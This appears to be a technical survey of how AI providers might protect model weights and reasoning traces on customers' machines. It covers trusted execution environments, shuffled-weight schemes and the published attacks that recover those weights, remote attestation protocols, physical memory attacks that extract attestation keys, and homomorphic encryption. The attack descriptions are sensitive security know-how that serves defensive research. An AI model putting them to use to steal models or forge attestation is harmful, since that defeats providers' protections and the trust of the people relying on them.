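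*ASGARD*, a 2025 system, avoids TrustZone's restrictions by using protected virtual machines on existing Arm chips. It gives these virtual machines secure access to the accelerator with almost no loss of speed, according to a summary in Security Boulevard (2026).

*AgenTEE* is the closest published work to the hypothetical bill checker. It runs an agent's control program, its language model and outside applications in separate virtual machines on the user's device. Each owner remotely verifies its own virtual machine before sending it the secret instructions, weights or code. An ordinary app passes in the user's requests and returns the answers.

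Because CCA chips weren't on sale, Abdollahi and colleagues imitated them on a cheap development board. A chatbot running the small model Llama-3.2-1B took 277.8 seconds per query without protection and 289.6 seconds with it. The largest slowdown they measured for a complete query was 5.14%. That is encouraging, but a prototype that takes nearly five minutes to reply is far from a usable product. The design also doesn't address physical attacks or side channels, which an owner with time and equipment could use.

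*AgenTEE* protects an agent's instructions and internal state, so it could probably protect a trace too, but it doesn't treat traces as a separate secret. No published design from 2026 appears to use a client's TEE specifically to hide reasoning traces. Defenses aimed at traces work in software. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a language model to rewrite each trace so that it stays correct but makes poor training material. The rewriting can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that reveals whether someone trained a student model on the text. This approach helps when a provider shows traces to customers.

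### Splitting a model between the TEE and an open GPU

Many TEEs can't use a GPU, and running a whole model on the CPU alone can be extremely slow. Researchers have therefore tried running only part of the computation in the TEE and leaving the heavy multiplication to an ordinary GPU, which the owner can inspect.

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) sorts the early schemes into five kinds. Four kept part of the network in the TEE, either the first layers, the last layers, a random selection of middle layers, or the largest weights. The fifth kept the simple operations in the TEE and disguised the weights it sent out. All five assumed that a thief could do little with the exposed part.

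The researchers tested this with an attacker who had public models and data from the internet, as a real one would. The attacker combined a public model with the exposed weights, then trained the result on a small number of the protected model's answers. The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made by an attacker who saw only answers. With no protection, the figure was 4.24, so splitting the model removed little of the attacker's advantage.

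TEESlice reverses the order of work in earlier schemes. The developer starts with a public model, which can safely stay on the GPU, then trains small private additions that fit entirely in the TEE. This protected the private part as effectively as shielding the whole model would, with about a tenth of the computation of the earlier schemes. It suits a company that adapts a public model, but not a provider whose entire model is secret.

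#### DistilLock and the shuffled weights

Later schemes leave almost all of a model on the GPU in obfuscated form. *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a customer who wants to train a small model on private data, with a secret large model as the teacher. The teacher runs on the customer's device, so the data never leaves it.

Before delivery, the owner of the teacher shuffles the rows of its weight matrices. If x is the data entering a layer, W the weights and π the secret shuffle, the TEE supplies xπ and the GPU holds πᵀW. The two shuffles cancel:

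(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

Without the trusted execution environment (TEE), the teacher applies shuffled weights to unshuffled data and produces nonsense. The TEE did only 0.44% of the computation for one test model and 1.11% for another. Copies that Mohanty and colleagues trained from the shuffled weights were on average 0.98 times as accurate as copies trained from random weights.

*DistilLock* is designed to let authorized customers distill the teacher model while hiding its weights and locking out everyone else. These customers receive the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which are more informative than text.

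It would also expose the entire reasoning trace. As the equation shows, the GPU obtains xW unshuffled. It also holds the correct token probabilities, so an owner watching the GPU could follow the trace one token at a time. A scheme can therefore hide a model's weights well without protecting what the model writes.

#### Recognizing weights by their direction

There are far too many possible shuffles for an attacker to try them all. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to guess if the secret model started as a public one. They treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. Extra training usually changes the directions only slightly. Shuffling reorders the arrows and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions.

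Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and private training changes them to (3.1, 4.0) and (4.0, −2.9). The owner halves the first, doubles the second and swaps their order, so the GPU holds (8.0, −5.8) and (1.55, 2.0). The attacker compares these with the public columns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. The similarity of (1.55, 2.0) is 1.00 with the first public column and 0.02 with the second, which reveals the swap.

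The ArrowMatch attack recovered private weights with over 98% accuracy. The stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made only from the original model's answers, and the figure for unprotected weights was 1.70. *DistilLock* builds on TransLinkGuard, one of the vulnerable shuffling schemes, so its shuffle would probably have the same weakness for any teacher model derived from a public one.

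Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed a defense called ArrowCloak. It turns each arrow by adding some amount of a secret arrow v:

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here wᵢ is the original column, w̄ᵢ is the disguised one, and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. Every column uses the same v, so the TEE can remove its effect from the GPU's result with little computation. The researchers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to solve.

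About a year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) broke ArrowCloak. The paper found that the security argument was backwards, because rewriting ArrowCloak to look like the hard problem doesn't prove that breaking ArrowCloak would solve that problem. The shared arrow also leaves a pattern across the whole matrix. An attacker can use standard linear algebra to estimate v from the disguised columns, remove it, and then match the columns to the public model. The attack needed no answers from the secret model and restored 99.92% to 100% of the matches. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

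Adding more secret arrows helped only partly. With 512 of them, agreement fell to 48.05%, but the attack still recovered 99.98% of the matches, and the TEE had to do more work.

#### Reusing secret noise

Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their main models, so an attacker would have no public ancestor to compare them with. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a public ancestor.

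Many schemes have the TEE add random noise m to data before sending it to the GPU. The GPU returns (x + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW. But calculating mW for new noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was trying to avoid. Designers therefore prepare a few noise patterns in advance and mix them in random proportions:

m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

The TEE stores each mᵢW and can combine them quickly, but every mixture depends on the same K patterns. An attacker who watches enough exchanges can identify what they have in common and remove it, much as someone can exploit a repeated nonce. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes and report that the method works on models with 405 billion parameters.

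The TEE must undo the disguise quickly. Simple operations make that possible, but they also leave patterns that an attacker can use. *SLIM*, a 2026 proposal by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a better balance. Inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for a model run entirely in the TEE, and attempts to steal the model worked no better than using its answers alone. But *LoRO* also builds its disguise from a small set of secret factors, so its results would be more convincing after a test against the 2026 attacks.

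*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) describes the common obfuscation methods in a single mathematical form and derives a general attack on them. It also adds two new components to fix the weaknesses, but nobody has had much time to attack these yet.

| Scheme | Protection for weights | Protection for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | In the TEE | Inside until the program releases its output |
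| *AgenTEE* | In the TEE | Inside, if only the answer leaves |
| TEESlice | Private part in the TEE; the rest is public | Not a goal |
| *DistilLock* | Shuffled, probably recoverable if the model has a public ancestor | None on the GPU |
| ArrowCloak | Broken in August 2026 for models with a public ancestor | Not a goal |

### What confidential inference costs

Slowdowns of 5% and 112 times can both be correct because the measurements use different baselines. The small figures compare a chip with its protection on and off, while the large ones compare a model confined to a processor in the TEE with the same model on faster, unprotected hardware.

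Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, made the first kind of comparison on Intel server processors. For Llama2 7B, the performance overhead was 4.8% to 6.2% with SGX and 5.5% to 10.7% with TDX. The TDX overhead reached up to 23.8% when they split the model across two processors, partly because the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between them. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, the overhead was 4% to 8%.

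Other measurements on the H100 vary widely. Biderman and colleagues found that their system handled 22% fewer queries with a model of 3 billion parameters but only 0.3% fewer with one of 32 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Results also differ on how serving many requests at once affects the loss. Chrapek and colleagues found that it shrank, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same for the newer H200, but Biderman and colleagues found that it grew with batches of 32 or more.

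Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, offer an explanation for much of this variation. The GPU calculates just as fast in confidential mode, but every instruction from the main processor has to cross an encrypted channel. On Nvidia's B200, sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. A test program that sent 181 instructions for each step became 2.41 times slower. When the researchers sent the instructions together, the slowdown was only 4%.

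The slowdown from trusted execution depends heavily on the choice of software. On a single B200, a standard setup lost 35% to 39% of its speed, while a well-configured one lost under 1%. Eight GPUs working together lost about 3%, because they also have to encrypt the data they exchange.

For a trace of 12,000 tokens generated at 50 tokens per second, a 3% slowdown adds about 7 seconds to a four-minute wait, and a 20% slowdown adds 48 seconds, so speed is no longer a strong argument against TEEs on recent servers. However, most customers' devices lack this hardware, and these speed measurements don't show whether the protection holds against the machine's owner.

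### Gemini on customers' premises

Google already puts a secret model on machines it doesn't control. Google Distributed Cloud brings Google's services to customers' own buildings, and IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported in April that Gemini was available on it in preview, using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Confidential computing keeps the customer's prompts and training data from the people who run the machines. When the companies announced the plan, IT-Online reported Nvidia's claim that it also protects Google by securing sensitive code in the Gemini models. An Nvidia executive quoted by Google Cloud names two of Nvidia's B200 server systems, sold by Dell, as suitable hardware.

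Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers the full Gemini model on servers that it or the customer owns. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* quotes Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, as saying that the installation is "completely outside of Google". The article adds that the model vanishes if someone cuts the power, which suggests that readable weights exist only in volatile memory. According to Cirrascale, customers can run the system with a network connection or "air-gapped", with no outside connection.

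Google can't monitor an air-gapped server for distillation, change a filter when a new attack appears or quickly revoke access. It has to rely on the hardware, the software it installed and its contract with the customer.

The contract probably provides much of the protection. Buyers of such systems are large organizations that Google can identify and sue, unlike a distiller with thousands of false accounts, and they have little reason to risk losing an expensive service by attacking it. But the October update described in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) is partly for defense and intelligence users, and an intelligence agency may have the skill and equipment to attack a chip. Google's willingness to sell to such customers shows considerable confidence in the arrangement, but it isn't evidence that the same protection would work against anonymous buyers.

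The public announcements don't make clear how these installations handle reasoning traces. If the whole model runs in protected memory, it also writes its traces there, and Google could let only the answers out. That would avoid sending traces from a distant server, but the customer could still ask the model to repeat its reasoning as often as the server's capacity allows.

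## Remote attestation and physical attacks on it

Before a provider sends a decryption key to a customer's computer, it needs to know that its own program will receive the key inside a genuine TEE. In remote attestation, the processor provides evidence of this by signing a statement about the code it has loaded, and the provider checks the signature. This evidence is reliable only if the machine's owner cannot obtain the signing key. In 2025, researchers recovered such keys from current Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

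### Releasing the key to one trace

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as the internet document RFC 9334, define three main roles:

- The attester is the machine that has to prove something about itself. It produces signed evidence.
- The verifier checks that evidence against the chip maker's certificates and a list of expected values.
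- The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing a key.

One use case for remote attestation is a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine learning model from the people who buy its devices. The model can already be on the device in encrypted form, and the manufacturer releases the key only after a successful attestation.

A provider could release the key to a reasoning trace in the same way. In the example of the company that checks its bills with a local model, the company's computer is the attester, and the provider is both verifier and relying party. The trace is already on the computer's disk, encrypted with K_trace, a key the provider made for this trace alone. The values below are invented and shortened.

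1. The provider's key server sends a challenge, a fresh random number n = 8f3a, and remembers it.
2. The program in the TEE creates a pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, pk, and use it to encrypt. Only the private key, sk, can decrypt the result, and it stays in the TEE.
3. The hardware looks up the measurement m = 41c7, the hash it computed when it loaded the program.
4. The hardware signs the evidence with its attestation key, AK:

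 E = (m, v, H(n ∥ pk))

 σ = Sign(AK, E)

Here v is the version of the processor's security firmware, and H is a hash function.
5. The computer sends E, σ and pk to the provider, with a chain of certificates linking the attestation key to the chip maker's root key.
6. The provider checks the signature, each certificate up to the root, and the chip maker's list of revoked certificates. It confirms that 41c7 is an approved program and that v is recent enough. It then recomputes H(n ∥ pk) and compares it with the value in E.
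7. If every check passes, the key server sends Enc(pk, K_trace). The program in the TEE recovers K_trace with sk and decrypts the trace.

The owner can record every message in this exchange without learning K_trace.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a "passport" model, in which a device obtains a signed result once and shows it to several relying parties. This avoids repeating the check, but the result is older each time it is used. A provider protecting its own secret has little reason to accept an old result when it can run the check itself.

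### Without the challenge or the bound key

If the provider left out the challenge, an owner who copied sk out of the TEE just once and saved the evidence from that day could unlock every later trace on any computer, with the TEE switched off. A fresh challenge forces the owner to get a new signature for each release from hardware that is still running an approved program.

The server has to remember each challenge until the answer arrives, which is a small exception to statelessness. Signed timestamps would avoid this, but many TEEs have no trusted clock. Birkholz and colleagues describe a compromise in which a central service regularly sends out a new number that many devices may use for a while.

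A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. The hardware may have measured the program at start-up, weeks ago, and an attacker may have exploited a bug in the program since then.

Suppose the evidence covers n but not pk. The owner runs the genuine program, passes it the provider's challenge and receives a valid signature. The owner then sends the provider this evidence with a different public key, whose private half the owner holds. All the checks pass, and the provider encrypts K_trace for the owner. Leaving out the key exchange is even worse, because an ordinary encrypted web connection usually ends in software the owner controls.

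*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses relay attacks on attested TLS, a family of protocols that tie attestation to an encrypted connection. Weak versions of these protocols include only a random number in the attestation evidence, while stronger ones also include details specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate.

The revocation check also needs protection against replay, since an attacker could answer it with an old response showing no revocation. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the results of the company's GPU attestation, includes a field that shows whether the revocation service returned the random number from the current request.

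### The Stanford protocol

Biderman and colleagues built a full system of this kind at Stanford in 2025, but it was designed to protect the user from the cloud operator. The user's laptop is the verifier and relying party, and the cloud server is the attester. The code is an unaudited research prototype.

The laptop and the server first agree on a new secret for the session. The server then sends evidence from its processor and its GPU, and the laptop compares the measurement of the server's software with a value that the researchers published. The two sides then encrypt, sign and number their messages, so nobody can alter, repeat or reorder them. Because each session has its own secret, someone who later steals a long-term key can't decrypt old conversations. The researchers' description doesn't specify whether the signed evidence covers the session key, the detail a relay attack depends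 on.

Attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, including the time spent contacting Microsoft's and Nvidia's verification services. Encrypting the messages added only milliseconds. When the server handled 4 to 16 requests together, as a chat service typically would, the whole system was about 28.5% slower with a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.6% slower with an 8-billion-parameter model. For a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs, the added delay was under 1%.

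Sakurai's measurements imply that verifying one piece of evidence from Intel's TDX takes about 14 milliseconds, so most of the 2 to 6 seconds must be spent producing and sending the evidence.

At the Stanford speeds, repeating attestation for each trace in a twenty-trace task would take 40 to 120 seconds in total. A provider would probably attest once per session instead and encrypt all twenty trace keys to the same pk. Anyone who stole sk during the session could then read all twenty traces.

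### What valid evidence doesn't prove

Attestation identifies the code that the hardware loaded, but that code may still have flaws, as noted in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's counterpart to TDX. If the approved program has a bug that lets the owner read its memory, its measurement is still 41c7.

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* adds that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. A public log of approved programs doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected them, but it prevents an operator from secretly installing a malicious one. Stanford's users need an audit or a log because they didn't write the server's software. The provider of a trace knows what 41c7 stands for because it wrote the program. The bill-checking company might want an audit, however, since it would be letting a sealed program read its accounts.

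Valid evidence also doesn't keep the program's output secret. An approved program passes attestation even if it displays the trace or its model repeats the trace when asked.

Attestation doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. A provider whose program runs on a customer's computer is always relying on a device that somebody else owns.

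### Phones and apps

Phones have their own attestation services, which app developers use against fraud.

| Service | What it vouches for | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Android Key Attestation | The phone's secure hardware holds a certain key, and the phone started in a certain state | The app's server, using Google's root certificates |
| Google Play Integrity | A request comes from an unmodified app on a device that Google considers genuine | Google, which returns a verdict |
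| Apple App Attest | A key in the Secure Enclave belongs to a genuine copy of the developer's app | The app's server, using Apple's root certificate |

An AI company could use these services to reject requests that don't come from its own app. This would make it harder for a distiller to run thousands of simulated phones, but it wouldn't protect an API that is open to any program.

None of the three services guarantees that text stays secret after the app receives it. With Android Key Attestation, a provider could encrypt K_trace to a key in the phone's secure hardware. The hardware would decrypt K_trace and pass it to the app, which would then decrypt the trace in ordinary memory. Anyone who controls the operating system could read it there.

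The checks themselves also fail at times. Attestation keys from Android phones have leaked repeatedly, and people have used them to make modified phones look untouched. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but revoking a leaked key from an older phone can also make honest owners' phones fail, because manufacturers put the same key into large batches of phones, commonly 100,000 or more, to protect users' privacy. Newer Android phones instead receive short-lived certificates over the internet, which limits how long a leaked key is useful. Even without a leaked key, an attacker can have a genuine phone answer the challenges on behalf of another device.

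### The attacks of 2025

In the fall of 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker needs physical access to the machine to connect a device to its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are two generations of memory.

| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | Attestation keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | Under €50 | Exposed on Intel |
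| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recovered |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers with DDR5; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 servers | Under $1,000 | Recovered on Intel |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and suggests that data center maintenance staff could carry it out. Intel confirms that both Battering RAM and WireTap can be used against SGX attestation keys. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap team built its device from second-hand electronics.

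*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for current machines because it extends physical attacks to DDR5 and TDX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for physical attacks at around $170,000, which made the attacks look feasible only for well-funded laboratories. They describe their own equipment as within reach of a hobbyist.

The Intel machine from which the researchers took the key had passed every check, and Intel's attestation system rated it "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. The forum review *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they then forged evidence with nonsensical measurements, and that this evidence still verified at the same level.

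On AMD's processors, the researchers recovered a signing key that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is a serious problem for anyone who keeps secrets there, but they don't report recovering AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai explains that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an attack on memory can reach them.

Chuang and colleagues also bypassed Nvidia's GPU attestation. They presented evidence from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, and ran the interface to a language model without TEE protection. A provider that relied on such checks could release its model and trace keys to an ordinary, fully readable machine.

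These results come from servers. A phone's memory is harder to reach because it is soldered in place, often on top of the processor. But TrustZone doesn't encrypt that memory, so an attacker who did reach it would have fewer protections to defeat.

### Physical access as somebody else's problem

Intel and AMD both say that their products do not promise protection against attacks of this kind. Intel kept its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and had already said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, for the two DDR4 attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it takes the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* on a report from a team that included the KU Leuven researchers.

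A complete fix would need new hardware. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change this with an update to existing processors. Intel recommends an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but not against WireTap or TEE.fail.

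Intel no longer sells the version of SGX that best protected against a hostile owner. That older version, which Intel dropped from ordinary PCs, resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write. Intel gave up that design on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes a security veteran named Moore, who found it surprising that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". According to the article, more than a dozen organizations gave their users confusing, misleading or false assurances about physical access. Some customers add their own protections. Meta told the publication that WhatsApp's system would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers,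 but didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

AMD has released fixes for at least one attack that needs physical access, even though it calls the attack out of scope. AMD's notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack and the fixes, which were released in December 2025. The notice lists a status bit next to each fix, presumably so that a verifier can check whether a machine has it.

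Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a data center, where the processor mainly has to stop hostile software. On a client device, it leaves the provider with no guarantee against the attacker it cares about, an owner who attacks the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues place an ordinary TEE in the middle of their scale of protection, and specialized hardware that resists someone opening the chip or disturbing its power supply at the top.

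### Forged evidence without touching the machine

In 2026, researchers found ways to forge AMD's attestation evidence with software alone. How AMD recovers from a leaked key helps explain what one of these attacks broke.

Each SEV-SNP processor contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, the processor hashes it repeatedly to get one secret for each firmware version:

s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

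Firmware version 9 receives the secret s₉ and signs its evidence with a key derived from that secret. Someone who steals s₉ can hash it to compute s₈, s₇ and so on, but can't reverse the hash to get s₁₀. If version 9 has a flaw, AMD releases version 10, and verifiers stop accepting anything older. The thief then can't use s₉ to sign evidence that verifiers will accept, even if they still have the machine.

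Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root seed, s₂₅₅, from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. With this seed, an attacker can compute the secret for every version, including ones that AMD hasn't released yet, so updates no longer help. The attack requires full control of the machine's software and firmware, which a device owner has.

AMD replied that the flaw that exposes the seed required no action, because an attacker must first exploit a previously disclosed vulnerability. That answer is weak because AMD designed versioned keys to prevent flaws in old firmware from endangering evidence from new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that on Milan such flaws still endanger it. Shen and Qin don't claim the same for later generations.

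Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes another attack, Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and write the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The researchers report a 100% success rate without physical access.

### One stolen key and many machines

A verifier can't inspect the machine directly, so it relies on a signature and a chain of certificates. Someone who has extracted the attestation key from one processor can therefore create evidence on a laptop with no TEE, enter the expected measurement, 41c7, and sign it. The provider's check gives the same result as it would for an uncompromised computer.

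A stolen attestation key also casts doubt on evidence from every uncompromised machine of the same type, since a verifier rarely knows which keys have leaked. Before the theft, valid evidence meant that a genuine processor had loaded the approved program. Afterward, it could instead mean that someone is using the stolen key, and a verifier that accepts any genuine processor can't tell which.

An attack on one machine does more damage if all the machines share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain service with a market value of about $57 million, gave the same master key to every computer that processed its private transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from the protected program on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the whole network. An AI provider that put one decryption key on all its customers' devices would take the same risk.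 If each trace has its own K_trace, a thief still has to request each key from the provider.

Requests for trace keys leave a record that the provider can use. According to Sakurai, the chip maker's certificates tie an attestation key to the processor it came from, so forged evidence still carries the identity of the compromised chip. A provider could limit each chip to, for example, 1,000 trace keys a day. If the provider took a week to notice a problem, one stolen attestation key would expose at most 7,000 traces. Such a limit would not protect a model's weights, because a thief needs to obtain them only once.

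Counting by chip reduces privacy because it lets the provider recognize the same device every time. Some attestation schemes protect users better by showing only that the signer belongs to a large group of genuine devices, but then the provider can't tell the chips apart and so can't set a limit for each one.

### What revocation can repair

Once a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can add the key's certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers that use the current list will reject new evidence signed with that key. This restores some trust in other machines of the same type, at least as far as that key is concerned.

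TEE.fail provided an early test of revocation. It set up a bot that produced fake evidence with a genuine SGX attestation key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. However, the sample checking tool that came with the bot used a stored copy of the old list, so it kept accepting the fakes, as would any verifier that doesn't refresh its list.

The researchers had announced what they were doing, but a distiller would use a stolen key quietly, and the chip maker can't revoke a key it doesn't know is stolen. Revocation also can't recall a trace someone has already decrypted or a trace key the provider has already released.

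Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a broader remedy for software flaws, in which Intel issues new signed components and relying parties use attestation to check that a machine has them. This restores trust in a whole product line when the update removes the flaw. It can't do so for TEE.fail, because the weakness is in the hardware. An owner could install the update, receive a new attestation key and extract that one as well.

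### Proving who owns the machine

Since current hardware can't resist these attacks, several groups are trying to prove that a trustworthy operator controls a machine. In Sakurai's system, an organization issues a second certificate by signing the identity number of each processor it manages, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the chip maker's evidence. If someone forges evidence with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere, the numbers don't match. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds, and the organization can revoke a machine without waiting for Intel or AMD.

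*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a similar signed statement for Intel's processors. AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and may require members to witness a machine in person before they vote to add it.

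All of these help someone who trusts the machine's owner. A bank, for example, could confirm that its data is going to a large cloud company's building. In the bill-checking example, the certificate would correctly name the bill-checking company as the owner, but the provider wants to keep that company out. To benefit, the provider would have to own the machine and keep it under guard on the customer's premises, or offer its secret models only to customers it trusts not to attack the hardware.

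## Computing on a trace that stays encrypted

Trusted hardware has to decrypt the trace on the owner's machine, so an owner who breaks the hardware can read it. Several branches of cryptography avoid this by computing on data that stays encrypted. Their security depends on hard mathematical problems, so taking the machine apart gives the owner no advantage.

| Tool | How it works | Who holds the key | Who sees the result |
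|---|---|---|---|
| Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) | A machine without the key adds and multiplies encrypted numbers | One party, usually the one that supplied the data | The key holder |
| Secure multiparty computation (MPC) | Each party holds a meaningless share of every number, and they compute together by exchanging messages | Nobody; reading the data takes the shares of several parties | Whichever parties the protocol names |
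| Functional encryption | A special key reveals one function of the encrypted data, such as a sum, and nothing else | An authority holds the master key and issues the special keys | Anyone with a special key |
| Program obfuscation | A compiler scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can understand its code | The key is hidden inside the program | Whoever runs the program |

### Adding numbers without decrypting them

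A toy scheme shows how homomorphic encryption works. The provider's secret key is p = 100,003. To encrypt a number m below 100, the provider picks two random whole numbers, e and q, and computes

c = m + 100e + pq

To decrypt c, the provider divides it by p, takes the remainder and keeps the last two digits. Suppose it encrypts 3 with e = 2 and q = 7, and 4 with e = 1 and q = 5:

Enc(3) = 3 + 200 + 700,021 = 700,224

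Enc(4) = 4 + 100 + 500,015 = 500,119

The client doesn't know p, but it can add the two ciphertexts to get 1,200,343. When the provider divides this by 100,003, the remainder is 307, whose last two digits are 07, the sum of 3 and 4. Cryptographers call a scheme with this property additively homomorphic.

Multiplication also works here, but only once. The product of the two ciphertexts leaves a remainder of 21,112, which ends in 12, as it should. If the client multiplies by Enc(3) again, the result should be 36, but decryption gives 10. This happens because multiplication quickly increases the random part, 100e, which is called noise. The last remainder should have been 21,112 × 203 = 4,285,736, but that number is larger than p, so dividing by p leaves a different remainder.

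Secure schemes use far larger numbers but have a similar limit on how many multiplications can be done in a row. A computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping refreshes a ciphertext so that the calculation can continue.

### Why a transformer is hard to run this way

Language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly multiply lists of numbers by weights and then apply non-linear functions. One of these functions, softmax, uses exponentials and division to turn scores into proportions. Zirilli, Marincione and colleagues (2026) explain that FHE ciphertexts support only addition, multiplication and rotation (shifting the numbers inside a ciphertext). The machine must therefore approximate every non-linear function with many additions and multiplications.

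A common approach is to use a polynomial. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a condition on its degree d that is enough for a chosen accuracy:

d ≥ h(C/τ)^(1/s)

Here h is half the width of the range of possible inputs, τ is the largest allowed error, and C and s describe how smooth the function is. Under this bound, doubling the range doubles the degree, which is a problem because language models produce a few values much larger than the rest. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduce these extremes by putting extra tokens before the input and spreading large values over many coordinates.

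*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-linear functions account for over 70% of the time an earlier FHE system takes to generate a token. The paper's own system computes the division in softmax with a second encryption scheme, based on lookup tables. In one test, this cut the time for a softmax from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds.

Depth, the number of multiplications in a row, is also a problem. That earlier text-generation system, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), allows 13 successive multiplications before a ciphertext needs bootstrapping. Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, each of which uses up this allowance several times. For each token, a layer takes *Cachemir* 3.02 seconds, of which 1.78 are bootstrapping.

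Ciphertexts are also very large. With the parameters in *Cachemir*, one ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers and can take roughly 10 MB, compared with 64 kB in the usual 16-bit format. Llama-3-8B's key-value cache for 1,024 tokens takes about 17 GB encrypted, compared with about 0.13 GB normally. At that rate, the cache for a 12,000-token trace would take about 200 GB. The text of the same trace takes about 48 kB with ordinary encryption.

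### Who would hold the key to the trace

Suppose the company that wants to check its bills on its own computer is continuing from a trace written by the provider's large model. The provider has encrypted the trace with FHE and kept the key. The company's computer can run a smaller model on the encrypted trace, but the answer is encrypted too, so the company has to send it to the provider to decrypt. The company benefits from keeping its accounts database in the building, but otherwise gains little over letting the provider run the model, which would be thousands of times faster.

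Decrypting answers on request is also dangerous. Authenticated encryption makes a server reject any altered block, but homomorphic encryption has to accept altered ciphertexts because every calculation alters them. The dishonest employee could skip the model and submit the encrypted trace as if it were the answer. The provider can't catch this by looking for copies of ciphertexts it has issued, because in the toy scheme, adding 100 to a ciphertext changes it without changing the number inside. The provider could compare the decrypted answer with the trace, but the employee could shift every letter of the encrypted trace by one before submitting it. The provider would need proof that the company ran the approved model, and producing that proof would require more computation.

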